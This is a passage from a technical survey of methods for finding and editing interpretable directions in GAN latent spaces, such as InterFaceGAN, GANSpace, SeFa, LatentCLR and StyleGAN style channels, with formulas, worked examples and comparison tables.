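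Moving codes along $n$ changed each of the five attributes in both directions. Heads turned smoothly even though the SVM had learned only from the labels "left" and "right", and the generator could produce profile views that were rare in its training photographs. The same method produced a direction for image quality. The researchers labelled 4,000 flawed faces by hand, fitted a boundary, and moved the codes of flawed faces across it. This repaired some visible errors without zeroing any units.

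### Why edits fail far from the boundary

Each entry of $z$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so the distance $n^T z$ follows the same curve. The boundary passed close to the origin here, so about 95% of random codes lie within two units of the boundary, and fewer than one in a million lie more than five units away. Shen and colleagues found that an edited face no longer looked like the same person beyond roughly five units.

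Moving a code five units from the boundary causes problems because the generator almost never received such a large component along $n$ in training. The code's overall length stays ordinary. A random code with 512 entries has a length of about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, and the move raises this only to $\sqrt{512 + 25} \approx 23.2$. If $\alpha$ grows much larger, $\alpha n$ dominates $z$, and different starting faces converge on the same extreme image.

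Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, found that large steps along an SVM "beard" direction in StyleGAN2's W space distorted the face. They take a long step only when a face is far on the beardless side, and then pull the edited code partway back towards the average code.

### Attributes that change together

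The cosine of two directions of length one, $n_1^T n_2$, is zero if they are at right angles and one if they are identical. A cosine of 0.52 between glasses and gender means that moving the code one unit along the glasses direction also moves it 0.52 units toward male along the gender direction. Shen and colleagues compared these cosines with the correlations between the attribute scores of the 500,000 generated faces.

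| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and smile | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Age and pose | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The two measures should agree if the linear assumption holds. The entries of $z$ are independent and have variance one, so the correlation between $n_1^T z$ and $n_2^T z$ is exactly $n_1^T n_2$. The close match is therefore good evidence for the assumption, at least in this generator's Z space.

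The overlap probably comes from the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people do. In *InterFaceGAN*, an extended version of the study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) scored the real CelebA-HQ portraits with the same network and found nearly the same correlations as in the generated faces. However, the scoring network would itself create a link in both sets if it scored people as older because they wore glasses. Still, the correlations changed with the data. Smile and gender were almost unrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, the faces used to train StyleGAN.

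Even a weak association in the data can be visible in an edit. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) built a smile direction from CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ, by subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Using this direction to remove a smile also made faces look more male. About 40% of the men in the photographs smiled, compared with 53% of the women, a correlation of only about −0.13 between being male and smiling. White removed the side effect by repeating some photographs until smiles were equally common among men and women, then averaging again. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) uses the same kind of balancing before fitting a linear classifier.

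### Projecting out the unwanted attribute

InterFaceGAN corrects a direction after fitting it. To age a face without adding glasses, it subtracts the part of the age direction that lies along the glasses direction:

$$n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}}^T n_{\text{glasses}})\, n_{\text{glasses}} = n_{\text{age}} - 0.38\, n_{\text{glasses}}$$

The cosine of the result with $n_{\text{glasses}}$ is zero, since 0.38 − 0.38 = 0. Its length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.38^2} \approx 0.925$. After rescaling to length one, moving a code one unit along the new direction still moves it 0.925 units towards old age, only slightly less than the 1 unit before the correction.

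Adding glasses while holding both age and gender fixed takes more care, because age and gender overlap with each other. The new direction has to be at right angles to the whole plane that the two span. It has the form

$$v = n_{\text{glasses}} - a\, n_{\text{age}} - b\, n_{\text{gender}}$$

and setting its product with each of the two unwanted directions to zero gives two equations:

$$a + 0.49\,b = 0.38, \qquad 0.49\,a + b = 0.52$$

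The solution is $a \approx 0.165$ and $b \approx 0.439$, which leaves a vector of length 0.84.

Subtracting the two projections one after the other gives a wrong answer. Removing age first leaves a gender component of 0.52 − 0.38 × 0.49 ≈ 0.33. Subtracting 0.33 times the gender direction removes that component, but the gender direction has its own age component, so the result has an age component of about −0.16. Adding glasses would then make people slightly younger. A copy of the project's code on Hugging Face solves the two equations together.

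In the published examples, ageing a woman's face along the original direction tended to turn her into a man, and the corrected direction largely prevented this. Correcting the glasses direction for both age and gender also worked. But in one gender edit that held age and glasses fixed, the hair blended into the background. Shen and colleagues suggest adding a background classifier to prevent this, since the method can hold an attribute fixed only if there is a classifier for it.

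### Measuring the side effects

The angle between two directions predicts a side effect but does not measure it. A direct measurement requires generating the edited image and scoring it again, as Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, did for rooms and outdoor scenes. They fitted boundaries for many concepts, moved $K$ codes by two units along each normal vector $n_i$, and computed the average rise in the score $F_i$:

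$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F_i(G(z_k + 2 n_i)) - F_i(G(z_k)),\, 0\big)$$

This formula picks out the concepts that a generator can vary. Every bedroom is an enclosed area, for instance, so a direction for "enclosed area" has nothing to change. Because the formula counts only rises in the score, even a useless direction gets a value above zero, so the ranking of concepts is more informative than the values. Directions that work include indoor lighting and room layout, which are properties of the whole picture that GAN Dissection's object units do not cover. In StyleGAN, changing the codes of the early layers altered the layout, the middle layers the objects, and the late layers the lighting and colours.

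Before projection, the side effects of an edit can be large. The extended study by Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 Progressive GAN faces along the glasses direction and re-scored them. The glasses score rose by 0.24 on average, but the gender score rose more, by 0.37, and the age score rose by 0.19.

The effects were also unequal. Moving along the age direction raised the glasses score by only 0.08, although the cosine between the two directions is the same whichever one is followed. Perhaps most faces are so far from wearing glasses that a small move doesn't add them, whereas any face can look a little older. The size of a side effect can't be predicted from the cosine alone.

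### Where projection fails

StyleGAN's W space was meant to separate attributes better than Z, and in several ways it does. Boundaries in W classify faces more accurately, and long edits in W damage other features less. Edits in W also preserve identity better, as measured with a face-recognition network. On a scale where 0 means no change in identity, adding glasses scored 0.49 in Z and 0.37 in W.

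Making a face older in W still tends to add glasses, even though the directions that InterFaceGAN finds there are almost all at right angles to each other. The edit raised the glasses score by 0.20 in W, compared with 0.32 in Z. Projection cannot correct this in W, because the age direction has almost no component along the glasses direction to subtract. It does work in Z, where the two directions overlap.

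If the glasses score depended only on distance from the glasses boundary, moving parallel to that boundary could not change it, so the linear model must be wrong somewhere in W. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN has learned old age and glasses as a single style, and that a linear classifier may place the boundaries inaccurately because codes in W are not normally distributed. Either way, near-zero cosines in W are poor evidence that edits are disentangled.

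Projection can also remove too much. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) edited the movements of individual facial muscles in a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of generator. Projecting out a glasses direction removed glasses that had appeared with certain expressions. But people often raise their cheeks when they smile, and projecting one movement out of the other removes this natural overlap as well as the unwanted part. The researchers therefore decided by trial which attributes to project out.

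Their other correction accounts for related movements while fitting the direction, by giving the model the labels for those movements too. They compared edited faces with real photographs of the same people making the intended expression, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score rose only slightly, from 0.813 to 0.823 with this correction and to 0.830 with projection added.

Recent papers still use the basic method with small changes. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) fits a direction to ages in years instead of to the labels "old" and "young". *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) uses SVMs to find directions among the vectors that represent a person's identity in text-to-image models. The survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes several editing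 methods that replace the straight line with a curved path or a new code computed for each face.

### Directions learned from a known transformation

Some directions can be found without labels because a program can make the change. A direction that White based on CelebA's "blurry" label sharpened faces but also brightened them, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs more often called dark ones blurry. White then blurred a set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Moving codes in the opposite direction sharpened faces without brightening them.

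Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, extended the idea to camera movements and colour. They used BigGAN, a generator that takes a latent code and one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. For a chosen transformation, such as zooming in by an amount $\alpha$, they applied ordinary image editing to the generated picture and searched for the direction $w$ that best reproduces the result:

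$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z + \alpha w),\; \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images. Shifting a picture downwards leaves an empty strip at the top, and the comparison skips such areas, so the generator has to fill them in. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass appeared below.

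These edits also have limits. A Persian cat stopped growing once it reached a certain size in the frame, no matter how far the code moved. Image quality, measured by FID, worsened sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and for zooms beyond a factor of eight. Paths that could bend got closer to the intended zoom than straight ones but produced less realistic pictures.

Jahanian and colleagues argue that these limits come from the training data. The same colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red. Zooming worked on laptops, which appear at many sizes in the photographs, but worked poorly on robins, which usually appear at about the same size. Across 100 classes, the spread of a property in the photographs correlated with how far the edit could move it, at 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom,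 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. These correlations are modest, and even for brightness the spread accounts for only about a third of the variation between classes.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence that the data limit how far an image can be edited. The researchers trained a small generator on handwritten digits, with and without shifted, zoomed and rotated copies of the images. With the copies, the digits kept their shape under larger edits, and training the generator and the direction together helped further. But on CIFAR-10's small photographs, none of the variants gave realistic results. The limit is not absolute, since StyleGAN could produce green faces, which its training photographs do not contain.

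A direction learned from an exact transformation can still change other properties of the image. In BigGAN, the brightness direction turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one, and in a Progressive GAN, zooming also changed the lighting.

### GANalyze: directions learned from a score

Nobody can write a program that makes a photograph more memorable, but a network can estimate how memorable it is. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used such a network to find a direction in BigGAN's latent space. Their assessor, $A$, was MemNet, which predicts how well people will remember an image. They trained the direction $\theta$ so that moving a code by $\alpha\theta$ would raise the predicted score by $\alpha$:

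$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta,\, y)) - (A(G(z, y)) + \alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

The class $y$ stays fixed, so the edit cannot replace a dull subject with a striking one. On new images, the predicted score rose by 0.68 for each unit of $\alpha$, below the target of 1.

A direction trained this way could exploit errors in MemNet to raise its scores without making images more memorable to people, so the researchers ran a memory test. Paid participants watched a stream of images and pressed a key whenever one repeated. The logarithm of the odds of recognising a repeat rose by 0.19 for every 0.1 added to $\alpha$. The odds roughly doubled from the least memorable versions ($\alpha = -0.2$) to the most memorable ($\alpha = 0.2$). In a separate test, people found the more memorable versions no easier to tell from real photographs, so visible flaws probably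 do not explain the effect.

The more memorable versions tended to have a larger, rounder and more central subject, brighter colours and a simpler background. To test size alone, the researchers trained a direction to enlarge the subject by roughly the same amounts as the memorability direction did. Over the full range, this raised the odds of recognition by only about a fifth. A direction for attractiveness, trained on another assessor, raised them by about a third. So the memorability direction works by changing several features at once. Such a mixture would be a fault in InterFaceGAN, but GANalyze is designed to reveal it, because nobody knew beforehand which visible features make an image memorable. *CogBlender* (2026) has the same aim for text-to-image models, with controls for memorability and for the emotions that a picture evokes.

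## Latent directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN and GANalyze can find a direction only for an attribute that somebody has thought of and that a network can score. Around 2020, several groups instead used a mathematical criterion to pick out a set of directions, then looked at the edited images to see what each direction changed. This can reveal attributes that nobody would have thought to label, but a direction can meet the criterion without having a simple description.

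### GANSpace: directions along which codes vary most

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. For StyleGAN, they drew a million random codes $z$, passed each through the mapping network to get $w$, and computed the covariance matrix $C$, which records how the entries of $w$ vary together. The variance of the codes along a vector $v$ of length one is $v^T C v$, so the first component is

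$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} v^T C v$$

Each later component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all earlier components. An edit adds a chosen multiple of a component to $w$.

The same analysis finds no meaningful directions in Z. The entries of $z$ are independent and all have variance one, so $C$ is the identity matrix and the variance $v^T C v$ is 1 along every unit vector $v$. PCA would still output 512 directions, but they would depend on chance differences in the sample, and a new sample would give different ones. W has distinct principal components because the mapping network stretches the distribution more in some directions than in others.

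In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance, whereas 100 random directions would account for about 20% on average. Large changes in shape and viewpoint appear only in the first 20 or so. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight coordinates of the latent code of a cat image and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

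BigGAN has no W space, so the researchers ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer. They then used regression to find the direction $u_k$ in Z that goes with component $k$:

$$u_k = \arg\min_{u} \sum_j \lVert u\, x_j^k - z_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the coordinate of sample $j$ on component $k$. One component zoomed in on the subject in every class tested. Others had effects that depended on the class. For example, a component that made pictures bluer could produce winter in one class and night in another.

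### Applying a component at chosen layers

A single component often changes several attributes. The second component of the face generator turns the head and also alters apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues therefore changed the code only at some layers, as W+ allows. The second component gives a purer rotation when applied only at the first three layers. The fifth component changes age, hairstyle and lighting, but it changes mostly lighting if the first five layers keep their original code.

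The analysis does not determine which layers to use. A generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components give 87,552 possible edits. The researchers searched these by hand, using an interface with a slider for each component, settings for the first and last layer, and a way to name the result.

Some directions found by this search still had side effects. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Other edits worked only on some images. The direction for wrinkles made adults look older but had no significant effect on children, and the one for lipstick did little to male faces. As with labelled directions, the likely cause is the training photographs.

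A generator trained without labels can confuse attributes that vary together in its training data. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) tested whether a StyleGAN2 would separate an object's gloss from the style of the painting. In an existing collection of images, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and a preliminary model showed signs of grouping images by brushstroke instead of gloss. The researchers rebuilt the collection so that the brushstrokes no longer varied with gloss. In the 16-layer W+ space of a model trained on the resulting 10,080 images, layer 6 captured gloss and layer 8 captured style. Layers can therefore separate attributes well, at least when those attributes vary independently in the data.

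### SeFa: directions with the largest effect on the next layer

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced a method called SeFa that needs no sampled codes, only the generator's weights. The first layer that receives the code computes $y = Az + b$, where $A$ is its weight matrix. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes the output to

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

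The change $\alpha A n$ is the same for every starting image. SeFa looks for the directions that make it largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2$$

At the maximum, $A^T A n = \lambda n$ for some number $\lambda$. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$, the vectors that this matrix rescales without turning. Each satisfies $\lVert An \rVert^2 = \lambda$, so the eigenvectors with the largest $\lambda$ have the largest effect.

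A small example shows the calculation:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A step of length one along $(1, 1)$, which is $(0.71, 0.71)$, changes the next layer by $(2.12, 2.12)$, a vector of length 3. A step of length one along $(1, -1)$ changes it by $(0.71, -0.71)$, which has length 1. A step of length one in the first coordinate alone produces a change of length 2.24.

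For StyleGAN, $A$ is the matrix that converts $w$ into style values, and stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions that apply to all those layers together. The calculation takes less than a second, compared with about two minutes for GANSpace on StyleGAN and an hour and a half for GANSpace on BigGAN.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the generator's weights, and GANSpace as PCA on latent vectors. If the codes $z$ are spread equally in all directions, the first layer's outputs have covariance $AA^T$, and mapping their principal components back to Z by regression gives the eigenvectors of $A^T A$. The two methods should therefore agree on a first linear layer, apart from sampling error and the rescaling that SeFa usually applies to $A$. They can differ in StyleGAN's W space, because GANSpace measures how far codes normally spread along a direction and SeFa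 measures how strongly the layers respond to it.

A large change in the next layer does not always produce a noticeable change in the picture, because later layers can amplify or suppress it. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five generators. For the first two layers, people judged that only 9 to 15 of the 50 directions obviously changed the content, and that about the same number were meaningful. Both counts were higher for the late layers.

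### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained the directions themselves. Their method starts with $K$ vectors $d_1, \dots, d_K$. For each training example, the program draws a code $z$, one of the directions $k$ and an amount $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and the generator makes two images, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon d_k)$. A second network, the reconstructor $R$, receives both images and predicts which direction was used ($\hat k$) and how far the code moved ($\hat\varepsilon$). Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor together, with the generator fixed:

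$$\min_{d,\,R} \; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k, \hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|\big]$$

The first term is minus the logarithm of the probability that $R$ assigns to the correct direction. If that probability is 0.5, and $R$ predicts a shift of 3 when the true shift was 5, the loss is 0.69 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.19. The loss falls when the directions' effects are easier to tell apart.

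Without the second term, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing. When the term's weight was 2 instead of 0.25, most directions became similar; for instance, they all zoomed. The researchers also had to fix the length of every direction at one, because very long directions made all images look alike too.

One of the directions in BigGAN turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. A supervised search could have found this direction only if someone had thought to look for it. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for saliency detection, the task of outlining the main object in a photograph. They generated images, moved each code along the direction, and labelled every pixel with a brightness below 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as part of the object. A segmentation network trained on these images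 and masks had a mean absolute error of 0.099 per pixel on real photographs from a standard benchmark. This was competitive with other methods that used only ImageNet class labels and no hand-drawn outlines.

### LatentCLR: comparing changes in the features

In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) replaced the reconstructor with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. For each code $z_i$ and direction $k$, the method records how the edit changes the activations of one of the generator's layers, a difference written $f_i^k$. The loss is

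$$\ell_i^k = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar changes. The numerator is large when direction $k$ changes different images in similar ways. The denominator is large when its effect resembles that of another direction. The direction need not be fixed, since a small network can also compute a different one for each starting code.

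Yüksel and colleagues trained directions on one BigGAN class, a bird called the bulbul, and these often worked on other classes. One that made the bird sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit or stand. On average, 100 survey participants judged 14.4 of the 32 bulbul directions meaningful, answered "maybe" for 10.0, and rejected 6.2. The researchers report that participants found about four fifths meaningful, but they count every answer other than "no". Counting only "yes" gives 45%.

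### Why a person still has to name the directions

Each method substitutes something measurable for meaning.

| Method | Property used as a sign of meaning | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | codes or activations vary widely along the direction | many sampled codes |
| SeFa | the direction has a large effect on the next layer | the generator's weights |
| Voynov and Babenko | a network can recognise the direction from two images | training a recogniser and the directions |
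| LatentCLR | the direction changes features consistently and distinctively | training the directions |

None of these properties singles out the attributes that people have words for. Suppose one axis of a latent space controls age and another controls glasses, both with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.35, as it was between the age and glasses scores of generated faces in the InterFaceGAN study. The first principal component is then $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a variance of 1.35, and it makes people older while adding glasses. The second is $(0.71, -0.71)$, with a variance of 0.65, and it makes people older while removing glasses. Both components mix the two attributes, even though the latent space has a separate axis for each. If the correlation were zero, every direction would have the same variance, so PCA would still not favor the separate axes.

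SeFa has the same difficulty. If the two coordinates in the matrix example stood for age and glasses, SeFa's top direction would change both equally. Recognition does not solve the problem either, because a network can distinguish "older with glasses" from "older without glasses" about as easily as it can distinguish age from glasses. A general theorem about unsupervised disentanglement, covered later, leads to a similar conclusion.

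Voynov and Babenko's measurements show how far recognition and meaning can diverge. Eleven people with a background in machine learning judged whether each direction worked consistently and changed one easily understood thing. The table gives the share of favourable judgements for trained directions, the coordinate axes of Z and random directions.

| Generator | Trained directions that the reconstructor recognised | Trained directions judged interpretable | Coordinate axes judged interpretable | Random directions judged interpretable |
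|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 47% | 0% | 6% |
| Anime faces | 99% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | 90% | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 85% | 69% | 66% | 19% |

For anime faces, a reconstructor identified random directions with 85% accuracy, though nobody found any of them interpretable. For celebrity faces, trained directions were hardly better than random ones. Although the latent codes have no preferred axes, BigGAN's coordinate axes did almost as well as the trained directions, probably because its generator feeds separate groups of coordinates to separate layers.

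Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Disentangled Manifolds in GANs*, state that recognition accuracy cannot measure disentanglement. They trained the reconstructor on two successive shifts and added a term that keeps the shifts for each direction close to their average. On anime faces, recognition accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%, but perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes during an edit, fell from 179 to 100. A lower value means smoother edits, though weaker edits would also lower it.

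### How the methods compare

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on a Progressive GAN by editing 2,000 faces and scoring them again. SeFa's directions for pose and gender raised the intended scores by 0.51 and 0.55, nearly as much as InterFaceGAN's, which raised them by 0.53 and 0.59. For age, SeFa's direction raised the score by 0.34 and InterFaceGAN's by 0.50. SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. Its entries for glasses and gender are identical, which implies that one direction served for both, and that direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet SeFa's criterion, so an attribute can be obvious to people and still rank low. However, SeFa found directions for hair colour and hairstyle, for which Shen and Zhou had no classifier.

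On a StyleGAN trained on faces, SeFa scored 0.38 and GANSpace scored 0.33 in the same kind of test, and people preferred SeFa's edits in 59% of comparisons. Their FIDs were almost the same, at 7.36 and 7.43.

Yüksel and colleagues edited 500 StyleGAN2 faces with each of three methods. The table shows the average scores.

| Edit | Before | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a smile | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
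| Remove a smile | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Make older | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Add lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

No method does best in every comparison. The researchers caution that step sizes are not directly comparable across methods, so SeFa's weak result for removing smiles might partly reflect a shorter step. The table also covers only the intended attribute. The researchers support their claim that LatentCLR has fewer side effects with a set of example images, in which GANSpace made a husky's tongue more visible as the dog turned.

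Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, judged GANSpace's edits to be varied and high-quality but often highly entangled. They tried replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent and need not be at right angles. On StyleGAN2, ICA with 100 components lowered the FID between original and edited images from 25.3 to 20.1, but with 20 components it gave no improvement, and on a smaller GAN it made almost no difference. FID does not measure entanglement, and the claim that ICA separates attributes better is based on looking at examples. Statistical dependence is also unlikely to be the main problem in StyleGAN2, since coordinates can be independent while each still changes several visible attributes. Härkönen and colleagues had found StyleGAN2's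 principal coordinates almost independent, with any two sharing at most 0.3 bits of information out of the 7 to 9 bits in each.

### Recent uses and tools

Some uses of these directions do not require them to have a human-readable meaning. DragGAN lets a user drag a point in a generated picture to a new place, then searches for a latent code that produces the result. *DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) restricted this search to the principal components of W+. With large steps, the search took 19 iterations using 128 or 256 components, compared with 44 without PCA. With medium steps, the search was faster without PCA (17 iterations against 22 to 40), and with small steps the PCA versions did not finish within the 150-iteration limit. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) presents GANSpace as a way to get more control and variety from a generator.

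Researchers who need directions with a clear meaning have begun to use other methods. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, needed controls with recognisable effects to study what AI models expect a "trustworthy" face to look like. Earlier experiments of this kind, with human participants, had used GANSpace. Cherep and colleagues rejected it because its directions "are not designed to be interpretable, and many remain entangled". This fits the earlier evidence, though they did not test it themselves. They used a newer text-to-image generator and a method that learned 64 candidate sliders for each subject, then picked ten by hand that were recognisable and useful. The other 54 were not necessarily meaningless, since using more sliders would have required more resources. *ELROND* (2026) also applies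 PCA to diffusion models, specifically to gradients.

Other work tries to make inspection easier. The earlier GANSlider interface gives users one slider per principal component, with previews of the resulting images. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) computed separate components for each neighbourhood of similar codes, reasoning that one set of straight axes fits a curved space poorly. Six local components reproduced the codes of animal faces more accurately than eight global ones. But when 15 students tried to recreate target pictures with both tools, they came about equally close with each, and LatentGandr took more time and interactions. With both tools, students found it somewhat unclear which features each control affected. Several said controls changed more than one feature at once, and some suggested adding labels.

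*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, lets users define the direction themselves. The user picks two contrasting groups, such as faces with short and long hair, from a map of generated images. The program subtracts one group's average code from the other's to get the direction, much as Radford and colleagues did in 2015, and the user can adjust the examples after seeing the result. The researchers treat the straight direction as an approximation that may hold in one part of the latent space and fail in another. They demonstrated the system on faces, cats and chairs but did not measure whether its directions have fewer side effects than those of GANSpace or SeFa.

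## Editing through single style channels and through text

Moving along a direction in W usually changes the style values of every layer, whereas an edit in S can change one value and leave the other 9,087 unchanged. Most of these values scale a single unit, so finding what each one controls also tests whether one unit can represent one concept.

### What one style value changes

Raising a style value makes its unit count for more at every position in the image. In StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues divide the scaled weights that produce each outgoing map by their overall size:

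$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{s_i\, w_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (s_i\, w_{ijk})^2}}$$

Here $i$ numbers the incoming maps, $j$ the outgoing maps and $k$ the positions within the filter. The real formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Because of the division, turning one unit up turns the others down a little. If 512 incoming maps had equal weights and one style value rose from 1 to 10 while the rest stayed at 1, the influence of the other 511 maps would fall by about 8%. *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (2020) argues that this step may prevent the generator from separating attributes well, and proposes a replacement in which each style value has its own matrix of features.

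Setting a style value to zero removes the unit from the next convolution everywhere, which is close to ablating it. Changing the value can only strengthen or weaken the pattern the unit already has in that image, whereas the insertions in GAN Dissection force units to a fixed level at a chosen place. Style values are therefore better suited to changing something already present, such as hair colour, than to adding a door to a blank wall.

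### Finding channels that act on one region

Wu and colleagues call each coordinate of S a style channel. To find channels that affect one part of the picture, they generated 1,000 images and computed a gradient map for every channel in each image. The map shows how strongly each part of the image would respond to a small change in that channel's value. A segmentation network marked regions such as hair and mouth in the same images. The gradient and segmentation maps both used a coarse grid of 32 × 32 cells.

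For each region $M_c$, the researchers kept only the strongest cells of the gradient map $G_u$, as many as the region itself contains, and computed an overlap score:

$$\text{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

Squaring the denominator favours small regions, where a good overlap is less likely to occur by chance. A channel's mask that covers half of a 20-cell mouth scores 10/400 = 0.025, while one that covers half of a 200-cell head of hair scores 100/40,000 = 0.0025. A channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most of the images and no other region does so more than half as often.

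| Training images | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active channels | Regions with the most channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (31%) | clothes (35%), hair (21%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15%) | windows (33%), wheels (27%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (8%) | bed (28%) |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers, where GAN Dissection also found most of its object units. The 3,040 channels in the blocks that convert feature maps to colours had no local effect, and disturbing them changed colours without changing shapes.

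A channel that acts on only one region of the face does not always have a nameable effect. Wu and colleagues examined the most localised channels for nine facial regions and judged for themselves which ones controlled something meaningful. Across all nine regions, they counted 82% of the top five channels per region as meaningful, 69% of the top ten and 57% of the top twenty. Some were very specific, with separate channels controlling whether the ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

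The gradient mask also keeps only the strongest cells, so a channel can pass the test while having a weak effect elsewhere. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an edit may change the style value by a large amount.

### Finding channels for a chosen attribute

A second search starts from example images. Wu and colleagues express each example's style values as distances from the average over all generated images, measured in standard deviations. For channel $u$, they take the mean $\mu_u$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_u$ of these distances over the examples, and rank channels by

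$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

Suppose two channels both average 2 over a set of grey-haired faces. If the first varies by 0.5 from face to face and the second by 2, their scores are 4 and 1. The first is a better candidate because its value is unusual in nearly all the examples, not just extreme in a few.

The researchers tested this on 26 facial attributes, using 1,000 examples of each chosen by a classifier, and inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those, the top-ranked channel did so.

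| Attribute | Channels found | Top-ranked of these (layer, channel) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 9, 6 |
| Grey hair | 1 | 11, 286 |
| Smile | 1 | 6, 501 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 15, 45 |
| Glasses | 4 | 3, 288 |
| Receding hairline | 4 | 5, 414 |
| Wavy hair | 5 | 6, 500 |
| Bangs | 8 | 3, 259 |

Searching only the channels that are locally active in the relevant part of the face greatly reduces the number of examples needed. For sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples were enough to put a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time. InterFaceGAN used 20,000 examples, half of them negative. Needing no negative examples also helps, because a set of "not blond" examples should cover every other hair colour.

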